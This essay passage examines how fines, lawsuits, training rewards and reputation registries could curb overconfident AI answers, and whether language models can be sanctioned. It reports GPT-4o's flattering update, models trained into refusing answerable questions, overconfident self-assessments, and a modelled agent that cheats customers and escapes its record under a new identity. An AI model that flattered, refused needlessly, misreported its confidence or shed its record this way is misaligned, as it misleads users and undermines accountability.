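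The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so a European in Walters's position would have to rely on defamation law. Information is also not a product under the directive, which leaves the status of a chatbot's advice unclear.

In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. A patient harmed by a chatbot's advice could argue that their case is different because a newspaper only carries information, while a chatbot is software that generates it. Courts will have to decide whether that difference justifies a different ruling.

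In 2024, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a broader remedy, which would give developers a legal duty to build models that give truthful answers and use open and democratic processes to work out what that requires. They were concerned about "careless speech", meaning answers with subtle errors, missing context or unwarranted certainty. One such answer may do too little harm to justify a lawsuit, but many together could degrade what a society knows. Existing duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions, institutions or sectors.

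Such a duty could address harms that no individual would sue over. But someone would have to decide what is true on contested subjects, and a government could abuse that power. A duty that punished only false statements would also have the same weakness as an excessive error penalty, because a developer could comply by making its model refuse difficult questions. A regulator could partly avoid both problems by checking calibration on questions with settled answers and counting needless refusals against the developer.

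### From outside costs to training rewards

A fine or lawsuit can make a model less overconfident only if the developer changes the model or the system around it. Benchmarks have the clearest influence on such changes. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data and training methods. They also note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This shows that Anthropic penalizes wrong answers when it evaluates the model, but not that it trains on that score.

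On the older AA-Omniscience questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model, but its accuracy was 5 points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Experiments that reward abstention often produce this combination of slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so Google may have trained the model this way. An instruction to be cautious, or a separate filter for doubtful answers, could also produce it, and the scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

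No public evidence shows that a court ruling has influenced a training reward. The Walters ruling came two years after ChatGPT made the false statement, and OpenAI had released several newer models by then. A lawsuit also concerns one answer among billions, so it gives the developer very little information about which habits to train away.

Legal threats seem more likely to produce a filter. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to produce his name or one of several others. A filter like this blocks the false claim, but it also blocks every true statement about the same person and leaves the model just as confident about everyone else.

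In at least one known case, training on users' reactions made a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

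## Whether a language model can be sanctioned at all

Every fine and lawsuit in the previous section was against a person or a company. Some philosophers think a model itself can't be sanctioned, because it has nothing to lose. If they are right, a reward that deducts points for confident errors isn't a social sanction, though it might still have some of the same effects.

### The argument that models cannot assert

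The philosophical debate is mostly about assertion, the act of claiming that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes a tradition, going back to Charles Sanders Peirce, that defines the act partly by its risks to the speaker. On this view, asserting something is like signing a contract, because speakers become liable to penalties if the claim is false, unless they have a good excuse.

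Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, apply this idea to language models:

1. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are.
2. Those who interact with an asserter must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.
3. Models that have only been through pretraining fail the first requirement.
4. Models that developers have tuned for correctness, or for sticking to reliable sources, may meet the first requirement but fail the second.
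5. So neither kind of model can assert.

The fourth step is the most contentious. In Butlin and Viebahn's account, a sanction requires that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They accept that people can track how often a chatbot is right, and that training on human ratings may make it sensitive to people's judgments. But they argue that a model has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it. They suggest that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

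Some compare a language model to a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it would be odd to say that anyone had sanctioned it.

### Is training just a feedback button?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that the thermometer lacks many other abilities that go with asserting. For example, it can't explain or defend its readings, whereas chatbots can explain and defend their answers. Some models also have internal states that resemble beliefs. In one experiment, researchers found a pattern of activity that tracked whether statements were true, and shifting this pattern made the models treat false statements as true.

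Williams and Bayne think that a thermometer with all these abilities would seem less clearly incapable of making assertions. They may be right, but being able to explain a reading wouldn't give the thermometer anything to lose.

Williams and Bayne's comparison with toddlers is more troubling for Butlin and Viebahn. A toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur learns from being corrected, although losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense. They call toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters", meaning that they have some features of asserters to some degree. Williams and Bayne agree that chatbots may not be fully sanctionable, but see this as a reason to place them partway along a scale.

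One could also reject the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes theories in which asserting something commits the speaker to answer challenges to it or withdraw it. Chatbots can do both, though imperfectly, and neither seems to require that being wrong is bad for them.

Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion also has some support that doesn't depend on whether models have interests. They require that the people who interact with a speaker can sanction it, but most of the people a model talks to couldn't give it a low reward, even if a low reward were bad for it. The people who rate answers during training are rarely the ones a released model later misleads, and a user's complaint usually changes nothing beyond that conversation unless the developer trains on it.

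Pressing the button does make the thermometer more accurate, though, which is what matters for calibration, so feedback can correct errors even in something that has no interests.

### Who is responsible for what a chatbot says

If a chatbot can't assert anything, someone else may be asserting things through it. In a 2013 paper, Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father has sent her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel thought that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

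This proxy view works best when an organization has adopted a system's outputs as its own, such as traffic fines that a police department issues using AI. Williams and Bayne object that usually no organization has adopted a general-purpose chatbot's outputs in this way. When a chatbot answers a user's question about a rash, for example, nobody at the company has seen or endorsed the answer.

They also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script makes no claim of her own, but a spokesperson who chooses her own words does. If the proxy view treats a chatbot like the reader, it understates what the chatbot does. If it treats the chatbot like the spokesperson, the chatbot must have the abilities that are in dispute.

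Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy view leaves listeners with nobody to hold to account. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, you owe that friend in particular a true statement, and an apology or excuse if it is false. Löhr imagines a home assistant that keeps learning after its owner buys it. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The company sold a device that makes mistakes while it learns, so in Löhr's view this particular mistake isn't the company's responsibility.

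He concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to such chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak. He prefers the first option.

A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's bad advice, so companies may find it harder to disown individual errors than Löhr supposes. But Löhr is concerned with what the speaker owes, such as an apology, and compensation from a company isn't the same thing. Chatbots already apologize readily, though, and calling them responsible would give users someone to blame without giving the chatbots a reason to be more careful.

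In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reaches a conclusion like Butlin and Viebahn's with a different argument. Cooperative speakers consider a listener's aims and try to get things right for the listener, which he calls discursive respect. People in a joint activity owe each other this respect, and anyone who accepts it without returning it is free riding. But he maintains that people don't owe it to language models. He concludes that the models don't have this respect for people, so they can't be cooperative speakers or make assertions as people do.

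This argument infers what models can do from what people owe them. Anyone unsure whether people owe models respect should be equally unsure of the conclusion. Almotahari also allows that people might learn from models as they do from reliable clocks. An owner can correct a clock even though clocks are incapable of respect.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the conversation is partly make-believe, in which users treat the chatbot as a fictional character who can assert things. Williams and Bayne object that this doesn't account for how much closer chatbots are to human speakers than calculators are.

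### Deterrence and selection

A penalty can reduce confident errors through deterrence or selection. Deterrence works on an agent that expects the penalty and wants to avoid it. Selection changes or removes whatever produced the error, whether or not it expected the penalty.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that societies can sanction AI agents without first settling whether the agents are conscious. They give four purposes for sanctions: deterring other agents, satisfying people's desire for justice, removing a faulty system and reforming it. Removing and reforming a system are both forms of selection.

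Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AIs without property have nothing to lose, but that AIs with property rights could be deterred like companies and people. This works only if the AI acts to protect what it owns. If an agent were indifferent to money, a court could empty its account, and the agent might stop running because it couldn't pay for computing, but the threat of losing the money wouldn't have deterred it.

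The rewards in the training experiments work by selection, so the model doesn't need to know that a penalty exists.

Suppose a model guesses nine times for every time it abstains, on questions where guessing loses points on average. If each round of training reduces the odds of guessing by 6%, the model will take about 36 rounds to abstain as often as it guesses. A person who understood the penalty and wanted the points could stop guessing before losing any.

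Anticipation would also have prevented the collapses in Che and colleagues' experiments, in which models stopped answering even questions they could reliably answer. Selection, however, can correct overconfidence that a model does not detect in itself.

Selection works on people too. A newspaper that drops a columnist for bad predictions publishes better predictions, even if the columnist learns nothing. But the columnist can take the same habits to another newspaper.

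### Penalties stated in the prompt

A penalty stated in the prompt looks more like deterrence, because it can change an answer before the model makes an error. Kalai and colleagues found that models generally abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, and He and colleagues trained a model to respond more strongly to such penalties.

These models take a possible penalty into account, which is part of anticipating it, but that doesn't show that they care about it. A student can take a practice test as if wrong answers lost points, even though nothing is at stake. In He and colleagues' experiment, training had rewarded the model for adjusting to the stated threshold, and this selection produced the behavior that looks like anticipation.

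People tend to stop taking a threat seriously once they see that nobody enforces it. A model that keeps no memory between conversations can't learn from earlier ones that a threat is empty, so the same threat in a prompt may keep working indefinitely. For the same reason, a real penalty after one conversation won't make the model more careful in the next, unless a developer uses it in training.

### One reputation, many copies

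A person's reputation follows them for years and from one subject to another. A doctor who was confidently wrong last winter is the same person this summer, and her colleagues remember the mistake. An AI agent has less continuity. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that developers can copy a model and run many instances at once, and that agents by default keep no memory between interactions. A model may also give different answers to the same question.

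Copying makes it easier to track a model's accuracy. If all the copies have the same parameters and instructions, an error by one is evidence about the others. A model can therefore build up a longer record in a day than a human forecaster could in a lifetime.

Replacing a model is a bigger problem, because the new version can behave differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 overestimated its own programming scores, while the newer Opus 5 mostly underestimated them. A user who had learned to lower the older model's estimates would have made the newer model's estimates less accurate by doing the same.

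A developer's reputation lasts longer than any version of its model. But many agents combine a developer's model with someone else's tools and data, and whoever runs them may be hard to trace. Leibo and colleagues note that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start another to escape its debts.

### When abandoning a reputation pays

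Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat its customers and start again under a new name. Customers give more business to agents with higher ratings and longer records. An honest agent earns a fee f on its volume of business v, while a dishonest one takes a share θ of that volume once and then pays k to get back into the market. The market may also require the agent to put up a stake, equal to a share s of the volume, which it forfeits if it cheats.

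Leaving out the costs of doing good work and tying up the stake, cheating pays more than honesty in the current period if

(θ − f − s)v > k.

Suppose an agent handles $100,000 of business a month, charges 5% and could steal half. Starting again under a new identity costs $5,000. Without a stake, the agent makes $45,000 by cheating and $5,000 by staying honest, so cheating immediately gains it $40,000, or eight months of fees. If the new identity could win back all the business in three months, the agent would lose at most $15,000 in fees, so cheating would be profitable. A stake of 40% of the monthly business would remove the immediate gain.

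A better reputation brings an agent more fees but also gives it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues also find that stakes make honest business less profitable and can affect how much effort an agent puts into its work.

An operator could exploit overconfidence much as it could exploit theft, by running an agent that promises a 95% success rate, collecting fees until its ratings fall, and relaunching it under another name. A lasting record could deter the operator, a person or company that can anticipate losses, even if the agent cares about nothing.

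### Proposals for lasting identities

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries for AI agents. One gives each agent an identifier, another stores customers' feedback, and the third holds other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs. As Gatta and colleagues explain, the identifier needn't lead to a real person or company, so an operator can abandon it and create another.

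Other proposals aim to make the link harder to break. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining a cryptographic identity, fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behavior, and a record of delegated liability. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes attaching lasting records of misbehavior to an agent and letting it pledge its reputation as collateral. The agent would also have separate reputations for different tasks, since an agent that is good at reviewing code may be bad at creative writing.

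Leibo and colleagues suggest that registrars could require a deposit or tie an agent to a human operator. If no owner can be found, a court could act against the agent itself, as courts already do when they seize a ship whose owner is out of reach. The court could take the agent's money, or revoke its registration and with it the right to do business. Another option is to let agents operate only under supervisors who share the penalties.

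It is unclear whether any of this would work. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described identity schemes for agents as too new to assess. Gatta and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, and there seems to be no field test yet of whether a lasting record makes agents better calibrated.

Customer feedback may also be a poor measure of calibration. Raters tend to like assured answers, and an operator with many agents could have them praise one another. A registry aimed at overconfidence would need to record each agent's stated confidence and whether its answer was right. It would also need to record which model the agent used, because an operator could replace the model and keep the agent's name.

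### Calibration without anything to lose

Someone can accept that models can't be sanctioned and still think better rewards will make them calibrated. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes confident errors to a reward for satisfying the user regardless of whether the answer is true. If that is the cause, a reward for honest confidence should help, whatever the model's moral or social standing. Damani and colleagues' results support this. Their reward removed most of the calibration error on familiar questions, and they didn't have to give the model interests or a reputation.

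Sanctions improve speakers' calibration, but they also give listeners a reason to believe a claim, because the speaker has a stake in it. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something publicly should stake some reputation on it. A model stakes nothing when it outputs 90% confidence, so listeners have to rely on evidence of how often the same version of the model has been right at that confidence on similar questions. Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so its good record on familiar ones would have misled listeners there.

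The developer chooses the reward, and one that expects to lose customers if its model admits doubt has a reason to keep the model overconfident. Sanctions may still be needed to make the developer choose a better reward, since the developer, unlike the model, can anticipate a fine or a loss of reputation.
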